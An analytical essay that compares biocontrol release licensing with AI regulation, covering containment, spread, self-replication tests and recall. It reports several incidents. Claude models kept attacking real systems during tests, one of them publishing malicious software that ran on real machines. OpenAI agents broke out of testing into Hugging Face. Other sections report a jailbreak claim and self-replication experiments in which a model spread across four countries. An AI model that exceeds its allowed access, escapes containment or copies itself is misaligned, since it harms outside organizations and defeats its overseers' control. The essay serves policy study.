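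Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, decided that it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, stopped when it realized that its target was unrelated to the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

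Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to do what people want. That seems mostly fair, since the models had been told something false about where they were. But containment still failed, and nobody noticed for months. The two affected organizations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't detected the activity either.

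These incidents show that an AI agent can do harm over a network while its weights remain on the developer's servers, whereas a beetle has to leave the quarantine station before it can do harm outside. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of these runs. A model scores well on cybersecurity tests by finding ways through barriers, so a high-scoring model is also likely to be good at finding faults in its own containment. Developers can cut every connection, but that makes the test less like the conditions they want to learn about.

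### Internal use and stolen weights

A developer can also use a model without releasing it. Its staff may use the model to write software or do research for months, with access to the company's own code and systems. This use could continue even if officials refused to license the release. Biocontrol researchers have no comparable use for a rejected beetle and can kill the colony.

Thieves might also want an unreleased model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard University (2024) examine licensing AI as governments license medicines. They point out that a medicine that fails its trials sits on a shelf, where there is little risk of anyone seizing it for another use. An AI model has little protection besides strong security and intellectual property law. Whoever stole the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards, and no official would have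 had a chance to refuse approval.

A licence that applies only to release therefore comes too late for all these harms.

### Moving the licence to an earlier stage

The obvious reply is to require a licence earlier. Carpenter and Ezell consider requiring one for large training runs, for certain later modifications, or for operating a large data centre. New Zealand's law on new organisms already does this through a separate approval for containment.

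Before training, officials have no model to test, so they would have to decide from the developer's plans, the security of its data centre and the behaviour of its earlier models. This is much like judging whether a quarantine station is fit to receive insects that nobody has properly identified yet. For AI that hasn't been released, the rules for quarantine stations are therefore a better precedent than the release licence.

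Rules like these might have prevented the Anthropic incidents. An inspector could have required careful checks of every path to the internet before the tests and monitoring during them, both of which Anthropic says would have helped.

In the OpenAI case, the agents got out through a fault that was unknown at the time, so an inspector would probably have missed it too. A rule requiring the company to stop testing after an unexplained breach and report it to someone outside would have been more useful. It might have kept the tests from resuming on 7 July.

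A regulator couldn't approve every run, since Anthropic alone had 141,006 to review. It could instead license the facility and set conditions for what happens there. For example, a developer might need separate permission before giving an untested model tools and any route to the internet. Internal use could have its own conditions, such as limits on which company systems the model may change. The agents' unauthorized access in May happened during training, so the conditions would have to apply from training onward.

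Such a scheme would involve officials much more in a company's daily work than a release licence does. They would have to know which models the company was training, which tests it was running, and when something had gone wrong.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Their main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Testing and the power to refuse reinforce each other, because firms test more thoroughly when the regulator's standard is higher than their own. A firm that expects to need approval for future products also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

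This last incentive might work well on AI developers, who depend on a stream of new models. It is weaker once a product has been approved, and biocontrol shares this weakness. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

They group the conditions for approval regulation under scope, observability and enforceability. They don't discuss biocontrol, but it meets the conditions rather well:

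| Condition | Biocontrol | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: a definable product and an identifiable applicant | One species, from a named laboratory | A few well-known developers, but many others can modify their models |
| Observability: tests that measure the risk, and a regulator who can check them | Host-range tests that another laboratory can repeat | Varied tests, many of them run by the developer on a private model |
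| Enforceability: a way to detect and punish unapproved activity | Border controls and a colony in one building | Large data centres are conspicuous, but small or foreign projects may not be |

A beetle is even easier to define as a regulated product than a medicine is. AI developers are easy enough to identify for now, but Carpenter and Ezell note that cheaper training could allow many smaller organizations to enter the field. Companies that build on someone else's model may also change its risks, and they often lack the information to test it properly. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a model new, which biocontrol officials rarely have to do for organisms.

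Observability is a bigger problem. FDA officials know most of what can go wrong with a medicine, such as liver damage, and have standard ways to measure it. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list all the serious harms, let alone assign probabilities to them. They compare adversarial testing of AI with bank stress tests, which examine only disasters somebody has thought of. American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

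Banks are also open to inspection in a way that AI developers are not. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American government agencies have over 60,000 bank examiners. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily let in three outside investigators for six days.

Biocontrol rules are easier to enforce than they look because hardly anyone wants to smuggle a beetle that eats moth plant. New Zealand's farmers showed that people may smuggle in a refused organism if they want it badly enough. Many people want powerful AI, but training an advanced model takes so much computing power, electricity and money that a government could probably detect it through the companies that supply them. This would work less well against a cheap modification of an existing model.

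Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for licensing advanced AI may not exist yet. They see enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, but not as permanent ones. The American law of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block new ones. The government began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they worked in 1962. Better science and a series of crises brought about these changes. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a poor plan for harms too severe to recover from.

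### Who can refuse an AI release

As of December 2026, the United States had no general licensing system for advanced AI, although the government had shown that it could stop a release.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, provides that nothing in its section on advanced models authorizes the creation of a mandatory licence (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). This is narrower than the Washington Times (2026) report that the order "explicitly prohibits" mandatory licensing. Congress could still create a mandatory licence, and officials could still use powers they already had under other laws.

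The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic a letter that placed its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was available to the public. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic could not give foreign nationals access, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company, and it shut off both models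 for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced model.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have found one for Mythos, and that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release but had failed to persuade it.

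Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details and that the only evidence it had received was a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no technical case that would let outsiders judge the danger for themselves.

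The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

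This was in effect a licence, with a refusal, conditions and an approval. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* that government researchers had tested the safeguards. But the government had published no standard that Fable had to meet, and it acted only after the release. Under export law, the legal issue was the users' nationality, which had little to do with whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic was, however, able to recall its models in an evening, which biocontrol officials usually cannot do with a released organism.

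The European Union has a firmer legal basis for refusing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that doesn't comply. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But providers don't need approval before releasing a model. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's prototype.

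Members of the US Congress have proposed several new powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from November, describes two that would apply before release:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
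- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

The FRONTIER Act would cover the right activities, but an emergency order is useful only if somebody knows there is an emergency. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. The bill's reporting and audit requirements might therefore matter more than the power to stop a model.

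The Sanders–Casar bill comes closer to the quarantine rule, under which nothing happens without permission. Its definition of superintelligence may be broader than the word suggests. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without authorization. The agents of July 2026 certainly had the second ability. If a model had to meet only some of the criteria, the bill might cover models that already exist.

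In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third measure, which would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters before any bill text had appeared. Even if the measure had been in force, its power to block releases would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype.

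The November elections improved the prospects for legislation, but it is still unlikely to pass quickly. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Crowell & Moring see openings for bipartisan bills but consider their scope and timing uncertain.

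### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing worry that it would protect the largest companies. According to Axios, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made sure the June executive order avoided licensing because he feared "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms come to control the rules. Large developers can afford compliance departments that a start-up may not be able to. Carpenter and Ezell lend this worry some support because they think approval regulation may work best in an industry with only a few firms. A government that wanted licensing to succeed could therefore come to prefer a concentrated industry.

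Entrenchment would be a weaker argument against a licence that applied only to models that cost huge sums to train, because most start-ups would never need one. Firms already training such models would still have an advantage over new entrants, but applying for a licence would cost little compared with training.

Delay is a serious objection too. American biocontrol researchers wait years for a permit, and an AI model would be long out of date by then. Even a short delay could do harm if the model finds security flaws, because the people who repair software need it as much as attackers do. Developers may also have to make a model less useful to win approval. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a new filter that flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

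A biocontrol release is permanent, so years of study beforehand may be worthwhile. But officials can withdraw a hosted model, so they could license it after a few weeks of tests and review the decision as evidence came in. This wouldn't work for published weights, which can't be withdrawn.

The hardest objection to answer is that other models would escape the licence. A developer in a country with looser rules can train a model and publish its weights for anyone to use. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement on rules would matter much more for AI than it does for medicines. They also note that looser rules abroad don't always persist. European countries once had weaker standards for medicines than the United States, and later moved towards the American approach.

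Biocontrol agents can also enter a country without approval. The cactus moth turned up in Florida in 1989 though no American official had approved it, probably from the Caribbean, where people had released it decades earlier. Even so, refusing a release usually keeps a biocontrol agent out of a country, at least for a time. Refusing an AI model achieves less if people can get the same abilities elsewhere, which was Anthropic's complaint about the order on Fable 5.

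That complaint applies to releasing a model when equally capable ones are already public, but it is a much weaker objection to rules for test environments. Hugging Face would have been safer in July if OpenAI had contained its prototype properly, regardless of what models were available elsewhere.

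## Spread through habitats against copying through networks

Officials who approve a weevil for one district expect it to spread to others, but they count on its habitat, including where its food plant grows, to stop it eventually. An AI model needs a network connection to reach a new machine and hardware to run on there, and these limit its spread quite differently from the way habitat limits a weevil's.

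### What holds a released insect back

Many released insects die out before they spread. Of 1,555 deliberate releases against weeds up to 2012, 982 (63%) established lasting populations. The rate was 67% for beetles and 52% for moths and butterflies. It was 38% for releases before 1900 and has been 35% in the Caribbean.

Small founding groups are especially vulnerable because their members may not find mates and one storm can kill them all. In New Zealand, the ecologist Jane Memmott and colleagues released groups of between two and 270 sap-sucking insects that feed on broom at 55 sites along a 135-kilometre line. Six years later, the insects survived at 22 sites. Larger groups did better, but a group's initial size affected its survival only in the first year. Colonies that survived that year had a 96% chance of lasting, provided nobody destroyed the site, and a few founded by two or four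 insects were still there after five years.

A colony that survives its first year still needs the right weather and enough food. An insect from the subtropics may die in a hard frost, or the local summer may be too short for it to finish developing. Biologists therefore compare the climate of the release area with that of the insect's native range. Food also comes in patches, so a beetle that eats only one species of thistle has to cross the gaps between stands, and a weak flier may never manage it.

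### The speed of an advancing population

An established population grows where it is, while some of its members wander outwards and start breeding beyond the old edge. Ecologists estimate how fast that edge advances with a formula that R. A. Fisher derived in 1937 for the spread of a gene. J. G. Skellam applied it to whole populations in 1951:

*c* = 2 × √(*rD*)

Here *c* is the speed of the edge. The growth rate, *r*, is how fast the population increases per head while it is small and food is plentiful. The diffusion coefficient, *D*, measures how quickly individuals scatter, in area per unit of time. If they wander at random, their average squared distance from the starting point after time *t* is 4*Dt*.

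Suppose *r* is 1 a year, so that a small population multiplies by about 2.7 each year, and *D* is 10 square kilometres a year. The edge then advances at 2 × √(1 × 10), or about 6.3 kilometres a year. After ten years the insect occupies a circle with a radius of 63 kilometres. Because of the square root, an insect that breeds four times as fast advances only twice as fast.

In 1990 David Andow and colleagues compared the formula with records of real invasions. For the cabbage white butterfly in North America, it predicted a spread of 13 to 127 kilometres a year, depending on which field measurements they used. The observed rate was 15 to 170. The formula was much less accurate for the cereal leaf beetle, predicting less than two kilometres a year when the beetle had spread at least 26. The formula assumes many short movements, but an insect carried by the wind or in a load of hay can start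 a colony far ahead of the main population.

Biocontrol agents can spread as fast as those two insect pests. The harlequin ladybird, which growers had released in continental Europe, reached Britain in 2004, where its release had not been licensed, and spread across the country at about 100 kilometres a year.

### Insects that cross borders

Biocontrol agents fairly often spread beyond the countries that released them. Of the 457 agents that Hinz and colleagues reviewed, 67 (15%) reached other countries naturally or through accidental transport. Fourteen of the 67 attacked non-target species after they arrived. Eight of those had also done so in the country where people first released them, but the other six had no such record there.

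That makes 21% of the agents that crossed borders, compared with 13% of all 457 biocontrol agents. An insect that becomes abundant is more likely both to cross a border and to attack something there, so the agents that crossed may not be inherently more dangerous. But the figures show that an agent that was harmless in one country can still cause harm in another.

The worst case is the cactus moth's arrival in Florida from the Caribbean, which Suckling and Sforza think was accidental and possibly natural. People had released the moth on the islands in the 1950s to control native prickly pears, which they then regarded as weeds. Suckling and Sforza rate its effect on one Florida cactus, *Opuntia spinosissima*, as "massive", their highest category, and consider attacks likely on about 87 native cactus species. None of the deliberate releases they assessed received that rating for harm in the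 area where the insect was meant to live.

Biologists found the moth in the Florida Keys in 1989 and near Charleston, South Carolina, in 2002. It had spread about 900 kilometres in 13 years, or nearly 70 kilometres a year. The moth's dependence on cactus did not protect Florida's native cacti. An island regulator could have described the moth's diet perfectly and still had no authority over the plants most at risk.

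Of the 457 biocontrol agents, 390 have no record of reaching another country without that country's approval. Seas, deserts and a narrow diet confine most of them, and spreading across a border usually takes years, which gives neighbouring countries some time to notice.

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a model depends on its file size and the connection speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries ten billion bits a second can move that in a little over 13 minutes, while a household connection of 100 million bits a second would need about 22 hours. Real transfers take somewhat longer.

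Over a network, a copy can reach another continent almost as fast as the next building, so there is no advancing edge and *D* does not apply. If every copy produced another every 800 seconds, a single file would become 1,024 in about two and a quarter hours. The insect with an *r* of 1 would need almost seven years to multiply that much.

Every copy is also exact, which software can confirm by comparing a short numerical fingerprint of each file, though people can alter a copy afterwards. A lone copy needs no mate, and the problems that Memmott's smallest groups faced have no equivalent for a file.

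*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models AI populations mathematically and counts only active systems that can help to add others. Copying a model's weights to a disk therefore does not by itself increase the population. The difference between copying a model and adding to the population is much like the one between releasing an insect and establishing it. A copied model can also fail to establish, if it reaches a machine that can't run it or if somebody notices and deletes it.

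### Hubs and thresholds

A disease dies out if each case causes, on average, less than one new case. Computer viruses follow the same rule, but the structure of the network affects how easily they stay above that level.

Let λ be the rate at which an infected machine infects each of its neighbours, divided by the rate at which infected machines recover. If all machines have about the same number of links, *k*, an infection can persist only when λ is greater than about 1 ÷ *k*. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani worked out what happens when some machines have far more links than others. The threshold then becomes approximately:

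λ = average of *k* ÷ average of *k*²

Squaring weights the best-connected machines heavily. Both networks in the example below have 10,000 machines and about the same number of links.

| Network | Average of *k* | Average of *k*² | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine has 5 links | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 9,990 machines have 4 links and ten have 1,000 | About 5 | About 1,016 | About 0.005 |

Ten hubs are enough to make the threshold 40 times lower. A hub has so many neighbours that it is likely to catch the infection early, pass it on widely, and catch it again after recovering. In some of the networks Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, the largest hubs keep getting bigger as the network grows, so the average of *k*² has no upper limit and the threshold falls towards zero. Even a very weak infection could then persist. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed this as an explanation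 for computer viruses that lingered at low levels long after people had software to remove them.

Real networks are finite, so they have a threshold, though it may be very low. A weak infection above the threshold may still reach only a tiny share of machines. Hubs are also an obvious place for defenders to start. Protecting the ten hubs in the example would raise the threshold back to roughly where it was.

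The Slammer worm of January 2003 is the best-known measured example of how fast a program can spread. It infected machines running a Microsoft database product, for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90% of those that were vulnerable.

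Slammer sent itself to addresses chosen at random, regardless of who was connected to whom, so it does not test the theory about hubs. It was also only 376 bytes long. A one-terabyte model is more than 2.5 billion times as large and could not spread in anything like the same way. Slammer is better evidence that nobody can organize a response within ten minutes, and that many owners leave known vulnerabilities unpatched.

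The most important hubs for AI are probably the websites where people download models and the cloud companies that rent out computers. Both can speed up copying enormously, but unlike the sea currents and hay lorries that spread moths, they can also refuse to carry a particular model.

### Three ways for copies to multiply

Talk of AI "spreading" can refer to three quite different things. Only one of them is much like a beetle breeding.

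In the most common kind of copying, a provider starts more copies of a hosted model on its own servers. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The provider decides how many copies to run and can stop them. This is closer to a grower ordering more predatory mites for a greenhouse than to a classical release, and a regulator could simply limit the number of copies.

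People can also download open weights and run the model themselves. These copies multiply because people want them, as a rabbit virus did when New Zealand farmers smuggled it from place to place. A popular model will cross borders at once, but a model won't spread this way if nobody wants it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains why the provider loses control at that point. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and disable any monitoring that came with it. If someone later finds a weakness, the developer can't patch the copies. AISI estimates from two sets of benchmarks that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A licence refusal that applied only to hosted models might therefore delay access to their abilities by less than a year, though the estimate comes from 2025 and depends heavily on the benchmark.

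The remaining possibility, which has the least evidence behind it, is that an AI system copies itself to new machines without anyone's permission. This would be the real counterpart of an insect population, since the copies could make more copies.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI tested models on 11 simplified versions of tasks that a self-replicating AI system would have to complete. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at getting a copy to run on a new machine and keeping access to it.

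AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. High scores on single steps can therefore be misleading. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again, but each attempt would give people another chance to detect it. AISI also found no evidence yet that models were spontaneously trying to replicate, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

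In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of the whole sequence. It told AI models to copy a working model onto another computer in a controlled network. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian news report, gives the results:

| Model doing the copying | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
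| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The OpenAI and Anthropic models had to copy Qwen because their own weights are not public. The 81% figure therefore measures Claude's ability to install another company's model, and only the two lower Qwen figures measure self-replication in the strict sense.

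In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread to four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped the run while the last copy was still working. The model averaged less than an hour per move, which is slower than the Slammer worm but much faster than any insect spreads.

Palisade had deliberately given the target computers security weaknesses. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought a company with even moderate monitoring would notice the copying, partly because moving 100 gigabytes to every new machine is conspicuous. He also pointed out that malicious software has copied itself for decades. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks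 the result suggests that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI.

Palisade's experiment can't settle this disagreement because it shows what models can do against weak defences, but not how many real machines are that weak. Anthropic studied cheap internet-connected household devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, which often have weak defences. It announced its findings on 12 October 2026, and the Straits Times summarizes them in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete the separate steps of replication but struggled with the whole sequence. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in tests with some of the security removed.

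Anthropic projected that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected such systems to spread slowly. The tests behind the projection were easier than real conditions. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter and so not an ideal source, reports that in the replication trials the larger model did the work and a smaller one was installed on the target devices, so the experiment did not show a small model spreading by itself.

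### Population size and growth

A self-copying AI system would still die out if it lost copies faster than it gained them. Crawley and Tanaka examine how this balance might depend on population size. If AI agents work separately, a large group has no advantage, because its gains and losses both rise in proportion to its size. If they pool what they learn, a larger group succeeds more often, and there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows.

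Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish in contaminated water survive longer in a group than alone. It is one reason small insect releases can fail.

Crawley and Tanaka illustrate the effect with invented but modest numbers. Sixteen AI agents succeed in 10% of their joint attempts to add members, but need 20% to replace their losses, so the population declines. Each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2.4%. A laboratory that tested groups of up to 16 would therefore see only decline, but a population above about 463 would grow, even if no individual agent improved.

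Group size matters because companies already run far larger groups of AI agents than they have tested on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI has published cybersecurity results for groups of up to 16 agents, but it used 10,000 for mathematics. Crawley and Tanaka propose increasing a group's size gradually and measuring how its abilities change. A licence could require this fairly easily for a hosted model.

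Crawley and Tanaka intend their model as a starting point, and two of its assumptions make growth look easier than it probably would be. They treat computing resources as unlimited over the range the model covers, and they assume that a larger population is no easier to detect, though ten thousand stolen accounts would surely attract more attention than ten. They don't claim that any present AI population is near the critical size.

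In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also draw on ecology, deriving three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models to illustrate a more general method. They discuss the method's limitations and its use in governance. Such indicators could help a regulator by describing a whole population of AI systems, whereas evaluations mostly describe one model at a time. But they need reliable measurements. Field biologists can estimate *r* and *D* by counting insects and recapturing marked ones. Self-copying AI has no field population to count, so any estimate of its growth has to come from simplified tests like Palisade's.

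### Whether hardware is AI's habitat

One could defend the comparison with habitat by treating computing hardware as AI's habitat. A copied file does nothing until a suitable machine runs it, just as a beetle's egg laid on the wrong plant won't produce an adult beetle.

This is a good reply for the largest models. To run at a useful speed, a one-terabyte model has to fit into the memory of specialized chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of this memory, which is barely enough, and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of these servers are in data centres, and their owners pay for the electricity and expect to be paid for their use. Very few of the millions of people who could download the model could run it on their own equipment.

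Hardware is in some ways easier to govern than a natural habitat, because a cloud provider knows which customer is using which machine, while no one tracks which plants each released weevil eats. A government could require providers to check who their largest customers are.

The reply becomes weaker as models shrink. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that spread to four computers, runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Banyan Hill reports that Anthropic's researchers divided a model with 26 billion weights among 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, or about $825 in total. The set produced 0.39 word fragments a second, so a response of 1,000 fragments would take about 43 minutes. A machine that slow is poorly suited to running an AI agent, but household devices are numerous and their owners seldom check what is running on them.

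Running a model of a given ability has also become much cheaper. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Prices reflect competition as well as hardware, so the hardware did not become 280 times cheaper, but smaller models could by then do what had previously required a large one.

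This makes hardware an unreliable boundary for a licence. Hardware limits who can run the best models at any given time, but the abilities that worried officials when they granted the licence later become available on cheaper machines. A regulator who approved an open-weight model in 2026 because few people could run it might have to defend that decision in 2028, when many more could. By contrast, a weevil that needs thistles will still need them two years later, and thistles will probably be no more common, especially if the weevil is controlling them.

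The comparison also fails for a more basic reason, which holds whatever hardware costs. A beetle does its damage where it lives, so limiting its habitat also limits the harm. Scarce hardware limits how many AI agents can run at once and how much work they can do, but it doesn't protect any particular place from them, because they can act at a distance, as they did against Hugging Face.

People can also rent hardware or steal access to it. Criminals have long broken into other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka see this as a precedent for what AI agents might do. An insect that feeds only on thistles, by contrast, can't spread beyond the places where they grow. The scarcity of hardware therefore does much less to limit copying when the owners don't know who is using their machines.

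### Recall

Biologists almost never eradicate an established insect. They can poison or trap it in one area, but survivors elsewhere breed and return. A rare exception occurred in Mexico, which found the cactus moth on Isla Mujeres, a small island off the Yucatán coast, in 2006, and on a neighbouring island soon afterwards. Workers destroyed infested cacti, set traps and released sterile moths, and in 2009 the government declared the moth eradicated from both islands. They had found it early, on islands where they could search nearly every cactus. The moth kept moving west on the American mainland and has since reached Texas.

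A provider can stop a hosted model within minutes of deciding to, but the decision may take much longer because somebody has to notice the problem first. In July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organizations, and it contained the incident about an hour later, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. OpenAI took 11 days to notice its own agents' activity that month. Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already done, and it cuts off every user, including customers who have built their business on it. The provider is still in a far better position than a biocontrol regulator, who may discover the damage just as late and have no comparable way to stop the organism.

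Published weights can't be withdrawn. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers only. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and takedown requests did not stop people from sharing them. Download sites can remove the files and cloud companies can refuse to run them, which would deter casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it.

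An insect that feeds only on its target dies out with it, but model weights on a disk will run just as well years later. Most old models do fall out of use as better ones replace them, and defenders have time to prepare for what the old ones can do. This somewhat reduces the concern about a model that helps people find software flaws, since owners can fix the flaws. It helps much less with a model that helps people make a biological weapon, because the instructions would work as well in ten years as they do now.

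A self-copying AI system would persist like the insect and spread as fast as the file. No provider could turn it off, as Anthropic warned in its October findings. Defenders would have to clean or disconnect machines one by one and repair the weaknesses that let it in. They did this with the Slammer worm, starting within hours by blocking its traffic. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but the computer could be reinfected until its owner installed the fix. Some owners never did, and Slammer was still turning up on the internet more than a decade later.

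## Evolution after release against software updates

A release licence usually names a species. This is a convenient unit because offspring belong to the same species as their parents, and a trained person with a microscope can generally identify an insect's species. But insects of one species can differ in what they eat from region to region, so a licence may cover insects that nobody has tested. The descendants of tested insects may also evolve. Officials who assume that an organism will stay as it was in the laboratory are relying on these differences being small or slow to develop.

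An AI agent's name covers much more variation, because a company can replace the model behind the agent overnight and keep the name.

### The wrong moths

The gorse pod moth, *Cydia succedana*, shows what can go wrong when a licence covers a whole species. Its caterpillars eat the seeds of gorse, a European shrub that is a serious weed in New Zealand. Researchers tested moths from southern England, concluded that they would attack only gorse, and released the species in New Zealand in 1992. A table in Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* lists the moth's predicted non-target attack as "None" and the observed attack as "Yes". The caterpillars turned up in the pods of several other imported plants, including Scotch broom, tree lupin and a kind of trefoil.

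*Why did specificity testing fail to predict the field host-range* (Paynter, Gourlay and colleagues, 2008) traced the mistake partly to where the moths came from. Researchers had tested English moths, but some of the moths they released were the offspring of Portuguese moths. Later tests showed that the Portuguese moths had a broader host range. They strongly preferred gorse when they had both gorse and trefoil, but laid about as many eggs on trefoil as on gorse when they had only one of the plants.

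In New Zealand, the moths often had no choice. The moth has two generations a year, and in southern England the second generation finds another gorse species in flower in summer. That species is uncommon in New Zealand, where the second generation emerges before the main gorse species flowers again.

Australia approved the moth in 2001 after tests on 79 plant species and varieties. To support the application, researchers had also checked pods at three New Zealand release sites in spring and autumn and found the moth only in gorse. Australia postponed the release when further surveys in New Zealand found the moth on tree lupin and trefoil. Later studies showed that nearly all attacks on other plants happened in summer, which the first check had not covered.

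Researchers then spent three years testing English moths on the lupins that Australian farmers grow. Department of Primary Industries Victoria's *Application to release the gorse pod moth, Cydia succedana* (2012) reports that 20% of larvae survived on white lupin and 14% on yellow lupin, compared with 44% on gorse. Survival relative to gorse was therefore about 0.45 on white lupin and 0.32 on yellow. Paynter later found that the lowest score for any plant attacked in the field was 0.34, which falls between the two. In another test the moths laid as many eggs on these lupins as on gorse, but none of the larvae on the lupins survived. The department argued that the crops would be safe because they flower at the same time as gorse and farmers harvest them in summer. It applied again in June 2012, 11 years after the first approval.

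The moth did little harm in New Zealand. Suckling and Sforza rate its effect on one of the plants, Montpellier broom, as minimal, and that plant is itself a weed. But New Zealand biologists concluded that people should release only tested populations. American regulators already require host-range tests on insects from each collection site, according to Barker, Pelosi and colleagues (2026) in *Climate‐Associated Genetic Variation in Native and Introduced Populations of Eustenopus villosus*.

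### How released insects adapt

Even the right population can change after it is tested. Insects can evolve quickly, and more than 500 species have developed resistance to insecticides, as Sentis, Hemptinne and colleagues (2022) note in *Biological control needs evolutionary perspectives of ecological interactions*.

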